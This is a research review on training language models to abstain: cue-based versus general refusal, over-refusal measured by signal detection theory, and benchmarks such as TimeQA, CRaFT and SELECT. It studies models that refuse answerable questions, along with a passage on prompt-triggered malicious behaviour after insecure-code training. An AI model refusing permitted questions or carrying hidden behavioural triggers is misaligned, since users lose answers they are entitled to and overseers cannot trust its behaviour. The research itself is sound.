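Nobody can list everything an ordinary language model has learned, so it is hard to tell whether a model declined a question because it didn't know the answer or because of how the question was worded. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by inventing the facts. They generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small GPT-2-type models on the profiles of 10,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people in those profiles, such as what Gracie Tessa Howell studied (biomedical engineering), and to reply "I don't know" to questions about people who had never appeared in them.

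In one experiment, the researchers varied how many of the six attributes the refusal examples covered, then tested each attribute separately. Refusals did not generalize from one attribute to another. For example, a model that had learned to say "I don't know" about a stranger's birth city would still make up the stranger's university. Presumably the model could tell that the person was a stranger, since it had to separate strangers from known people to do well on birth cities. But it had learned to connect being a stranger with "I don't know" only for the kind of question that the refusal examples covered.

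The training data encouraged this because the ordinary question-and-answer examples covered all six attributes. A model trained to refuse only questions about birth cities also saw thousands of questions about universities, all with answers. Real training data can easily have the same structure when a developer adds refusals for a few kinds of question to a much larger collection in which every request gets an answer.

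Another experiment tested the effect of wording. In the refusal examples, the researchers linked the question's template to an attribute such as profession, while questions about known people used all the templates equally. The stronger the link, the better the template predicted whether the response would be "I don't know". As the link grew stronger, the models answered fewer questions correctly about known people and declined fewer questions about unknown people. The facts stayed the same, so a model that used only its knowledge should have done equally well at every setting. Both kinds of error are consistent with the models relying partly on wording instead of knowledge.

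Cues can also suppress abstention. Wang and colleagues made surnames predict attributes, much as names ending in "kov" often go with Russian birthplaces. The stronger the link, the less often the models declined questions about unfamiliar people, and the more often they answered with the attribute the surname predicted. Models with about a billion parameters were no more robust than models with 100 million. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found the problem in ordinary open models too. Refusal training turned 82% of errors into refusals when no strong learned association was behind them, but only 33% when there was one, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

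### Taking the instruction away

In December 2025, a team using reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations directly tested whether abstention depends on an instruction. The team's main training rewarded models for declining unanswerable questions and brought large gains on SelfAware and on SUM, a set of unanswerable maths problems. For the test, the team trained a model on prompts, only half of which told it to respond with "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the team removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero.

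Half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction, so its absence was not new to the model. The meaning of the zero depends on how training scored responses to those prompts. If it rewarded only attempts at an answer, the model learned what the team taught it, which was to decline when instructed to and answer otherwise. But the team's description of the test mentions no other difference between the two halves, which suggests that "I don't know" earned the same reward in both. In that case, the model had an incentive to decline without the instruction but never did.

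Even then, the result might have arisen because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces. A model given the instruction will probably admit ignorance occasionally from the start, so the training has something to reward. Without the instruction, it may never admit ignorance during training, in which case the reward for doing so can't change its behaviour. To check, researchers could first fine-tune the model on some written refusals without the instruction, then repeat the experiment. If accuracy still fell to zero, this would be a much less plausible explanation for the dependence on the instruction.

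Either way, the trained behaviour could be switched on and off. The team advises developers to put an explicit instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a conversation. That is sensible, but an instruction isn't enough on its own. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) found that models with 2 to 7 billion parameters kept answering questions that the supplied documents didn't support, even when the prompt explicitly told them to refuse. Training probably adds something that an instruction doesn't.

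In the same work, however, caution that the model learned on short answers spread to long ones, which a rule tied to one answer format wouldn't predict. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the team also reports that its models often avoided errors by writing brief, uninformative answers, and answers that make fewer claims usually contain fewer mistakes. When the team rewarded the model for making more claims, its answers became longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers.

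Researchers have found similar switches for behaviour unrelated to ignorance. Training on insecure computer code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on such code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models behaved well with an ordinary prompt or none, but became malicious when the prompt was "You are evil". They were also malicious to some degree with prompts that merely mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code", so the switch didn't depend on the exact words or even on their moral meaning.

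*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines what prompts that bring back a trained behaviour have in common, using two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. The closer a prompt brought the model to its internal state during training, the more strongly the behaviour returned. Similarity of wording or meaning predicted the return less well. This is only a correlation, and nobody has shown that it holds for abstention. If it does, a score of zero without the original instruction wouldn't mean that the model had lost the ability to abstain. A paraphrase of the instruction, or an ordinary request that put the model in a similar state, might bring abstention back.

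Some evidence suggests that models detect more unanswerable questions than they decline. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), models that reason at length before answering showed signs, while reasoning, of having detected that a question had no answer, and then often answered it anyway. At least in these models, the failure seems to lie between detecting that a question is unanswerable and declining to answer it. The paper proposes monitoring the model's internal states as it reasons and adding a guiding instruction when they indicate that it has detected an unanswerable question.

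Arora and colleagues deliberately trained a model to vary how readily it abstained according to the wording of the prompt. They ended each maths problem with one of five suffixes, ranging from advice always to attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", and gave a larger reward for abstaining under the more cautious ones. They then tested the model on AbstentionBench with the same suffixes. Its average F1 for abstention was 0.68 with the most cautious suffix and 0.47 with one of the more optimistic ones, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family. So the training carried over from maths to subjects such as history and medicine, which a narrow rule about maths problems could not explain. But this improvement appeared with a cautious suffix the model had seen in training, and the same model did worse than the ordinary one when given the more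 optimistic suffix.

In much of the evidence for a general skill, including An and colleagues' results and the R-Tuning tests on unanswerable questions, the prompts invited the model to abstain. Such invitations also affect models without any special training. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, an explicit option to abstain increased abstention far more than altering the input did. The results from trained models show that caution can transfer across subjects when the prompt invites it, but most users don't include such an invitation.

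### From dates to other questions

A missing instruction can't explain the failures that Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Silence Is Golden*, because their prompts told the model to print "No Answer" whenever a question had no correct answer. They trained models on TimeQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, each paired with a long passage. One question asks who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. It has no correct answer, but GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, named Pierre Fabre, who is the correct answer for 1968 to 1974.

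The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B and 7B). They used supervised fine-tuning on both sizes and reinforcement learning on the smaller one. Before the reinforcement learning, they briefly fine-tuned the model on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the model received 2 points for an exactly correct answer, 1 point for a correct "No Answer", and part of a point for an answer that shared some words with the correct one. It received nothing for answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one.

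On TimeQA itself, the reinforcement learning seemed to work very well. Counting correct abstentions as well as correct answers, the 1.5B model gave exactly the right response to 43.4% of the easier questions, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was wider on the harder questions (35.8% against 30.0%).

The researchers then tested the models on three other datasets. SQuAD also supplies a passage with each question, and its unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones. Of the 3,000 questions sampled, 1,531 were unanswerable. The other two datasets, MMLU and HellaSwag, are multiple-choice. MMLU is the exam that R-Tuning used, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. The researchers made 240 questions (12%) in each of these two datasets unanswerable by removing the correct option. The table gives the number of correct abstentions, then the number of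 wrong ones, for models trained on the easier TimeQA questions.

| Model | SQuAD | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 1,266 / 1,047 | 18 / 103 | 36 / 267 |
| 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,052 / 665 | 28 / 133 | 43 / 161 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 / 4 | 8 / 1 | 5 / 1 |
| 7B, before training | 193 / 19 | 17 / 60 | 7 / 44 |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,062 / 330 | 42 / 92 | 33 / 134 |

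Correct abstentions on SQuAD fell from 1,266 to 11, the most dramatic change, but this drop exaggerates what the model lost because the untrained 1.5B model barely distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It said "No Answer" to 83% of the former and 71% of the latter. Its abstentions were also easy to shift. On TimeQA, adding one unanswerable example to the prompt made it abstain more often, both correctly and incorrectly.

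A better comparison is with the trained model's performance on TimeQA, where it abstained on 123 of 322 unanswerable questions (38%) and on 9% of the answerable ones. On SQuAD it abstained on less than 1% of either. Whatever let it notice that a date didn't fit didn't help when the passage lacked the answer for some other reason. Asked which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy, the model replied "Netherlands", although according to the passage the bowl is often used there. The training had apparently taught it to find the phrase that best matched the question.

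The cue account explains only part of this. A model that had learned a narrow rule about dates should have behaved on SQuAD much as it did before training, but its correct and incorrect abstentions both almost vanished. The readiness to answer carried over from TimeQA, which isn't surprising, since 88% of the training questions had answers and a correct answer earned twice as much reward as a correct abstention.

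Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the 7B model's recall on SQuAD from 13% to 69% and its false-abstention rate from 1% to 22%. The share of its "No Answer" responses that were correct fell from 91% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalize beyond the training domain, but these results look like substantial generalization with a substantial drawback. A purely date-based rule would not have produced hundreds of new correct abstentions on questions mostly unrelated to dates.

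On the multiple-choice tests, the same 7B model still missed most of the unanswerable questions. Its recall rose from 7% to 18% on MMLU and from 3% to 14% on HellaSwag. The training may have helped more on SQuAD because SQuAD, like TimeQA, has a passage that either contains the answer or doesn't. The multiple-choice tests require the model to reject every option, which TimeQA never did. The training seems to have taught the model more than how to handle dates, perhaps to check whether a passage supports an answer, but not to recognize unanswerable questions in general.

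The difficulty of the training questions also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning on the harder TimeQA questions, the 7B model did about as well on SQuAD (1,031 correct abstentions and 359 wrong ones), but its results on the multiple-choice tests barely changed from before training. The 1.5B model made fewer correct abstentions than before training on all three tests. After reinforcement learning on the harder questions, it abstained correctly only once on SQuAD.

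### When half the questions have no answer

Only 12.4% of the easier TimeQA training questions were unanswerable, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on a balanced set in which half of the questions had no answer. The model then abstained on every question, including all 322 unanswerable and all 2,544 answerable questions in the TimeQA test.

The rewards explain much of this. Assume that there is no credit for partly correct answers and that the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. When 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, always abstaining earns an average of 0.124 points per question. Always answering earns 2 points for each correct answer on the other 87.6%, so it earns more if the model gets even 8% of those right. When half of the questions are unanswerable, always abstaining earns 0.5 points per question, and always answering earns more only if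 the model gets more than half of the answerable questions exactly right. That would have been hard for the 1.5B model, which managed about 44% even after the original training.

A model that could distinguish the two kinds of question would score higher than either fixed policy. But it would have to learn the distinction, while a model that always abstains only has to learn to say "No Answer". Always abstaining is the simplest cue-based rule, since every request triggers it.

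Arora and colleagues show why a model that has learned to abstain too often may not recover. When it abstains nearly every time, standard reinforcement learning has fewer attempted answers to compare, and the updates that could make it answer again shrink towards zero. In a maze task, a small network could look for the goal, which earned a reward of 1, or retreat to an easily reached safe square. After training, it always retreated if retreating earned 0.3 or more, and never retreated if it earned 0.1. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters collapsed in the same way on maths problems when abstaining earned 0.4.

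Their solution changes what the training maximizes. Instead of the average reward, it uses a weighted sum of two logarithms:

(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log *P*(no error)

Here *c* sets how much the developer cares about avoiding errors, and abstaining counts as "no error" but not as success. As the model gets closer to always abstaining, *P*(success) approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so training still pushes the model strongly to attempt answers. With this change and the same value of 0.4, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended training answering correctly 21% of the time and abstaining 58% of the time. The collapse in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from the rewards and the training method rather than from a small model's inability to learn the distinction.

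### How much small models and narrow data explain

Those who expect models to learn a general skill can reply that it had little chance to develop in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, trained them on one dataset, and counted only the response "No Answer" as an abstention.

The response format probably explains the least. A strict count misses doubt expressed in other words, but the prompt told the model exactly which words to use, and in the Bowl of Hygieia example the model gave a plain wrong answer with no hint of doubt. A fixed phrase might still do harm during training, because a model can easily learn to attach it to superficial features. Work on harmful requests gives this idea some support. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training models only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals of harmless requests that look harmful,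 without making the models less safe.

Size matters more, but its effect is inconsistent. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models transferred better, and in the TimeQA experiments the 7B model gained more from supervised fine-tuning than the 1.5B model. But other small models, including Arora and colleagues', have done well outside their training data. *Abstain-R1*, with 3 billion parameters, refused unanswerable SelfAware questions more reliably than any other model in its comparison, including some much larger ones, though this could also reflect greater reluctance to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining on medical questions. Small size alone therefore can't explain the failures. Nobody has repeated the instruction-removal test or the TimeQA transfer test on a model as large as those most people use.

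The objection about rewards is stronger. A model trained mostly on answerable questions, with double the reward for answering them, has had very little training in abstention, so its failure to abstain on SQuAD is poor evidence about what better abstention training would do. Without that result, the case that models learn cues rests on the instruction-removal test, the weak multiple-choice results after supervised fine-tuning, and the experiments with fictional people.

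The narrowness of the data is the best explanation of the multiple-choice results, but accepting it means accepting much of the sceptics' claim that a model trained on one reason for abstaining learns mainly about that reason. To answer them, a developer would have to show that a model trained on more varied data learns more than a longer list of rules. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, refusals did not spread to the remaining attributes even as training covered more of them, which is discouraging. But their models were tiny and had learned only about fictional people, and six facts about each person provide little variety.

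## The case that training mainly makes models more reluctant to answer

Training may simply make a model less willing to answer any request, whereas a general skill or a collection of cues would lead it to decline only certain ones. In a test that contains only unanswerable requests, this reluctance looks like successful transfer. This is an interpretation of results that no group of researchers defends as a theory of abstention training, and it may fit one training run but not another.

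In the extreme case, a model in the TimeQA experiments abstained on every question once half of its training questions had no answer. Most increases in reluctance are milder and harder to spot.

### Discrimination and threshold

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested whether people could hear faint tones. A listener who always says "yes" scores a hit on every tone, and so does one with excellent hearing. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two by also counting false alarms, which are "yes" answers when no tone was played.

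Applied to abstention, the theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence that it should decline, and that the model abstains when the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the evidence lies for requests that call for abstention and requests that the model could answer. The standard measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(abstention recall) − z(false-abstention rate)

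The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A model that declines both kinds of request equally often has a d′ of 0. A second measure, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is positive for a model that leans towards answering and negative for one that leans towards abstaining.

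Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model with different methods, and both copies end up with a recall of 80%.

| Invented model | Abstention recall | False-abstention rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 14% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Copy A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Copy B | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Copy A has become much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, while Copy B has not improved. Copy B's recall doubled only because it now declines on less evidence, and it withholds half of the answers it could have given.

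The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of request. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory for cases where it doesn't. A change of threshold alone can then shift d′ somewhat, so small differences in d′ are weak evidence of a difference in how well models tell the two kinds of request apart.

Training can shift a model's threshold for saying yes without significantly changing its discrimination, or how well it tells the right cases from the wrong ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a particular tool was wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They made the models readier to say yes by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to their activations, a technique called activation steering. Then they trained each unsteered model to imitate its steered copy. In all four models,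 this shifted the threshold with no significant change in discrimination, and the shift carried over to six other benchmarks, two of which didn't use yes-or-no answers. Training on the correct answers raised discrimination and also moved the threshold.

Dong and colleagues made models more willing to act rather than abstain, but their result is relevant here because a change in willingness alone generalized widely. Broad transfer of abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognize when it doesn't know something.

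Both kinds of change also occur between releases of commercial models. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested models acting as agents on some tasks that they should carry out and others that they should not. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the criterion shifted towards acting. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78.

### A second look at the evidence for a general skill

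In "Alignment for Honesty", the prudence and over-conservativeness scores correspond roughly to recall and the false-abstention rate, so they can be used to estimate d′. On Non-AmbigQA, the prompt alone and the Absolute method both give a d′ of 0.80, so all of Absolute's gain in prudence could have come from a lower threshold for abstaining. Confidence-Verb reached 1.13, so its added phrases about confidence seem to have made the model better at recognizing which questions it couldn't answer, not just more cautious.

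R-Tuning's replacement version was worse at distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't on unseen subjects (d′ of about 1.0) than on new questions from the trained subjects (about 1.8). On unseen subjects, its criterion also moved towards abstaining. Together, these changes explain why its recall held up while its false abstentions tripled.

The 7B model trained on TimeQA is a similar case. Its recall on SQuAD rose from 13% to 69%, but its d′ rose only from 1.08 to 1.26. At its new false-abstention rate of 22%, it would have reached about 63% recall even if its discrimination had not improved. Most of the apparent transfer therefore came from a lower threshold for abstaining, and the rest from a modest improvement in discrimination.

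### Why refusal-aware tuning over-refuses

Refusal-aware tuning often leads models to refuse questions they could have answered, though developers don't intend this. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces this over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data.

The conflict that Zhu and colleagues call static arises when questions with nearly identical activations in the model receive opposite labels. A model might have equally little information about two minor footballers but happen to get one birthplace right. It is then trained to answer one question and decline the other, although its activations for the two are almost the same. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs when they compared the activations for "I don't know" questions with those for the rest. They also give a mathematical reason to expect them. A tiny change in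 the activations can make a different word the most probable one, which turns a right answer into a wrong one, while the model's certainty (how concentrated its probabilities are) changes only gradually.

Contradictory labels alone should make a model both refuse questions it could answer and answer questions it should refuse. The mix of training examples probably explains why most of the mistakes are refusals. These experiments used four "I don't know" examples for every example with an answer. A model that can't tell two questions apart will match the most labels by giving the more common response to both.

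The dynamic conflict arises because training changes what the model can answer while the labels stay fixed. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, so that the training added no new facts. Among the MMLU questions where the model had given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. Refusal-aware tuning would have kept teaching the model to decline many of these questions. The 69% figure overstates the problem, though, because it includes even a rise from 20% to 25%. On TriviaQA, the share that improved was only between 12% and 23%.

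Their remedy, CRaFT, selects the training examples in two steps:

1. Discard the questions the model got wrong at first but did better on after the preliminary fine-tuning.
2. From the rest, keep the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.

The table shows the percentage of all questions that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered correctly and the percentage it answered wrongly. The model declined to answer the rest. The researchers trained one version on MMLU and tested it on ARC-Challenge, another multiple-choice exam. They trained a second version on TriviaQA and tested it on NQ.

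| Method | MMLU (trained) | ARC-Challenge (new) | TriviaQA (trained) | NQ (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Prompt inviting abstention | 50.0 / 17.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

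Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a fix for over-refusal, but across two models and four tests, it gave fewer correct answers than ordinary refusal-aware tuning in seven of the eight comparisons. It does better on their own score, which subtracts a multiple of the wrong answers from the right ones and is zero for a model that declines at random. On MMLU, for example, CRaFT gave about 11 points fewer correct answers and 12 points fewer wrong ones than ordinary tuning, so it was better at choosing which questions to decline but also declined more of them.

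The NQ column has the clearest case of a model becoming more reluctant to answer without getting better at choosing which questions to decline. After refusal-aware tuning, the model declined 57% of the questions, but it was right on 40% of those it still answered, the same as before. Declining questions at random would have worked as well. With the prompt and no training, the model was right on 45% of the questions it answered and kept nearly twice as many correct answers as the tuned model did.

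However, fine-tuning itself may have damaged the model's recall of facts. A control model that received the same kind of training without any added refusals was right on only 30% of the NQ questions it answered. Compared with that control, the refusals were somewhat selective. The ARC-Challenge results are also evidence against pure reluctance, because refusal-aware tuning reduced wrong answers by 3.3 points and correct answers by only 1.2. The model seems to have applied what it learned to questions in the same multiple-choice format, but not to NQ's search-engine questions.

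### How far refusals spread from one topic

In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) built a benchmark called SELECT to test whether making a model decline questions about one concept also makes it decline questions about related ones. They took 394 harmless concepts from a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are related, and made models abstain from one concept at a time. After a model had learned to decline questions about rivers, for example, they asked it about narrower concepts, such as the Nile, which it should also decline, and about neighbouring and broader ones, such as oceans and bodies of water, which it should answer.

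SELECT tests whether models abstain on a chosen topic, such as rivers, even when they could answer many questions about it. Its results therefore show how refusals spread once a developer has introduced them, but not whether a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge.

Vasisht and colleagues compared activation steering, two kinds of prompt, and two kinds of fine-tuning. With most combinations of technique and model, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions about the target concept. The abstention rate was 19% lower on average for the concept's descendants, the more specific concepts that fall under it. The table averages the results for the four open models that received every technique.

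| Technique | Declines the target | Declines narrower concepts (generalization) | Answers neighbouring and broader concepts (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 92% | 72% | 67% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning plus preference training | 63% | 46% | 85% |

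Preference training uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to give the better one. Here it undid much of the abstention that the model had learned from the fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning generalized best, and Vasisht and colleagues recommend it where abstention needs to extend beyond the trained cases. But it also made the models decline 31% of the questions they should have answered, compared with 14% for steering. If the generalization scores are treated as recall, d′ is about 1.3 for fine-tuning and 1.4 for steering. d′ measures how well a model separates questions it should decline from those it should answer. These figures are rough because they come from averages over models, but the two techniques seem to have done this about equally well, with fine-tuned models declining more of both kinds of question. Fine-tuning also had an advantage because its training data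 included refusals about some of the narrower concepts.

The spillover was worse with combined concepts, such as bodies of water in England, where fine-tuned models answered only 48% of the neighbouring questions they should have answered. Missing knowledge explained at most 35% of the failures to generalize. For example, a model that should decline questions about rivers might answer one about the Nile because it doesn't know that the Nile is a river.

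The questions that models wrongly declined were all closely related to the target. SELECT therefore shows reluctance spreading to similar questions, as it would if models had learned too broad a cue for refusing. It doesn't test whether a model that has learned to refuse questions about rivers also becomes more reluctant to answer questions about tax law.

### Measuring knowledge-aware refusal

To compute d′, a researcher must first decide which requests call for abstention, which is easy for false premises but harder for knowledge gaps. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this decision by using a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse harder questions than easier ones, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated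 to difficulty.

The researchers first let the model answer or refuse each question. They then ask the refused questions again, instructing the model to answer every one, and count how many it gets wrong. From these counts they estimate the correlation that would best explain the overlap between refusals and errors.

They then gave five models four system prompts that ranged from bold to cautious, and tested them on SimpleQA. The refusal rate varied about four times as much as the Refusal Index. Overall, the cautious prompts made the models refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse, though Gemma-3-12B was much less stable than the others. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern for refusals of unsafe requests.

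These experiments changed the prompt, not the model's parameters, so they can't show what abstention training does. They do show how easily a developer can raise a refusal rate. Pan and colleagues also found that a model's developer predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did, with Anthropic's Claude models scoring highest. Since developers differ mainly in how they train, some training presumably does improve discrimination, but the comparison doesn't show which part.

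The index fell when the models had to rely on unhelpful text. It averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, 0.32 when the supplied passage lacked the answer and 0.24 when passages contradicted each other.

### Models that look things up

Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's prompt. The search sometimes returns nothing useful. A model that can answer correctly without the documents should then ignore them and answer.

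Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B with ten irrelevant documents per question. Before any abstention training, the model refused 36% of the questions it could have answered unaided and 26% of those it couldn't. After R-Tuning, it refused 68% and 65%, respectively. The F1 score for refusals rose from 0.34 to 0.58, but nearly all that had changed was how often the model refused. It was still slightly more likely to refuse questions it could answer unaided than those it couldn't, so its d′ was just below zero.

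Another form of training did much better in the same test. The researchers put irrelevant documents into the training prompts and set the target as the correct answer for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones. Refusals rose to 54% on unknown questions and fell to 27% on known ones. A change of threshold would have moved both rates in the same direction, so this model must have become better at telling the two kinds of question apart. But its training conditions were the same as the test's. When one of the ten documents contained the answer, it still refused 17% of known questions, while the untrained model refused none. It had apparently learned to use its own knowledge and pay less attention to the documents.

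In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested three models that other researchers had trained specifically to abstain. A search supplied the models with passages from a March 2025 copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft. When asked about features that the game's makers added later, such as the protection that copper armour gives a horse, one of the trained models, Trust-Align 3B, admitted that it lacked the answer 89% of the time, compared with 36% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 44% of the questions that the wiki did answer. The search had failed to find the right passage for 9% of those questions.

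Thakur and colleagues also plotted 40 other model configurations by how often they abstained correctly and how often they attempted answerable questions. Abstention training had moved the three models along the frontier formed by the best of these configurations, not past it. This result counts less against the training because the three models are small (3 or 7 billion parameters) and some of the others are far larger. One of the three comes from *Abstain-R1*, which reports only a modest increase in false refusals and better accuracy on answerable questions in its own tests. How reluctant a trained model seems therefore also depends on which tests are used.

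### Invented concepts, with answerable questions added

UnknownBench includes the answerable questions that the R-Tuning refusal tests lacked. It pairs them with FalseQA's questions based on false premises and NEC's questions about invented things. It also adds a third set, RefuNQ, whose unanswerable questions are real search queries with some nouns replaced by made-up ones.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used it to test a method called Recall Rewrite. They split each response in an ordinary training set into separate claims and asked the untuned model several differently worded questions about each claim. They then removed the claims the model couldn't recall consistently, and replaced the response with a refusal if too little was left. The table compares Qwen3 4B after ordinary fine-tuning with the same model after Recall Rewrite. The false-abstention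 rates can be calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report, because each test contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Test | Ordinary: recall / false abstentions | d′ | Recall Rewrite: recall / false abstentions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% / 12% | 1.37 | 64% / 23% | 1.12 |
| NEC | 44% / 12% | 1.04 | 66% / 27% | 1.05 |
| RefuNQ | 51% / 24% | 0.72 | 79% / 47% | 0.88 |

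Recall and F1 rose on all three tests, but the false-abstention rate roughly doubled on each. Discrimination fell on FalseQA, stayed the same on NEC and rose slightly on RefuNQ, so the average hardly changed. We would expect these results if training mainly made the model more reluctant to answer, and Becker and colleagues themselves describe the method's effect on factual writing as a "more conservative response policy".

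Their evidence that the refusals were well aimed is weak. Asked for short biographies of 500 people, the Recall Rewrite model refused 252 times, compared with 4 for the ordinary model, and almost all of its refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. But only 36% of the ordinary model's claims in this test were supported by the evidence, so it must have invented something about nearly everyone, and almost any set of refusals would have passed this check. The Recall Rewrite model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, most of which asked for creative writing and required no particular knowledge.

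Another experiment counts against the simplest version of the reluctance reading, in which a model refuses more because it has seen more refusals. Becker and colleagues made three training sets with the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary responses, varying only the facts in those responses. When the model already knew all of the facts, it later refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half of them, it refused 13, and when it knew none, it refused 4. So the refusals had little effect unless the model knew the facts in the ordinary responses. The model must have been responding to the contrast between the refusals and those responses, which is a step towards linking refusal with ignorance, even if it then refused too readily.

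An and colleagues note that abstention training can also leave models too ready to answer, as the reinforcement learning on TimeQA did.

### When over-refusal is worth its price

Developers can reply that they sometimes want a model that is reluctant to answer. One wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a hundred unanswered questions, so a hospital might accept a model that doesn't answer half the questions it could answer correctly.

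The strength of this reply depends on how well the model can tell which questions it would get wrong. Under the scoring rule from *Honesty over Accuracy*, which deducts λ points for a wrong answer, the original LLaMA3 model in the CRaFT experiments earns 40.3 − 59.7λ points per hundred NQ questions, and the version with refusal-aware tuning earns 17.2 − 25.6λ. The tuned version scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.68, but by then both scores are negative, and a model that refused every question would do better by scoring zero. Refusals that are no better than chance cannot turn a negative score into a positive one.

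On MMLU, by contrast, the refusals were selective. The original model scores 66.8 − 33.1λ, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer, so it is worth using only when λ is below about 2. CRaFT scores 53.3 − 9.6λ, which stays positive until λ reaches about 5.6. It gets 13.5 points fewer correct answers, but people can use it for questions where mistakes are more than twice as harmful. When λ is below about 0.6, the original model is still the better choice.

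A single model usually serves people with very different stakes, and training sets one level of caution for all of them unless the prompt can adjust it. Arora and colleagues trained their model to adjust its caution in response to cautious and optimistic suffixes. Models without such training respond poorly to stated stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although its instructions set the confidence threshold at 10%. It also cites work in which the instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. Including "Unknown" among the answer options can also have a large effect. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models given that option chose it on 85% of the questions where it was the right answer and on 35% of those they could have been expected to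 answer.

Pan and colleagues' experiments show that a prompt can often make a model more cautious. A hospital that needs only more caution can use a prompt and remove it for low-stakes questions. Training is slower, more expensive and harder to reverse, so the best reason to use it is to make a model better at choosing which questions to decline.

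## Do models have a single internal signal for not knowing?

The argument that models can learn a general skill of admitting ignorance assumes that their activations already distinguish what they know from what they don't, so training only has to link the words "I don't know" to that distinction. If nothing inside a model separates the footballers it has facts about from those it doesn't, training can make it decline more often, or decline certain names, but can't make it decline specifically when it lacks the facts.

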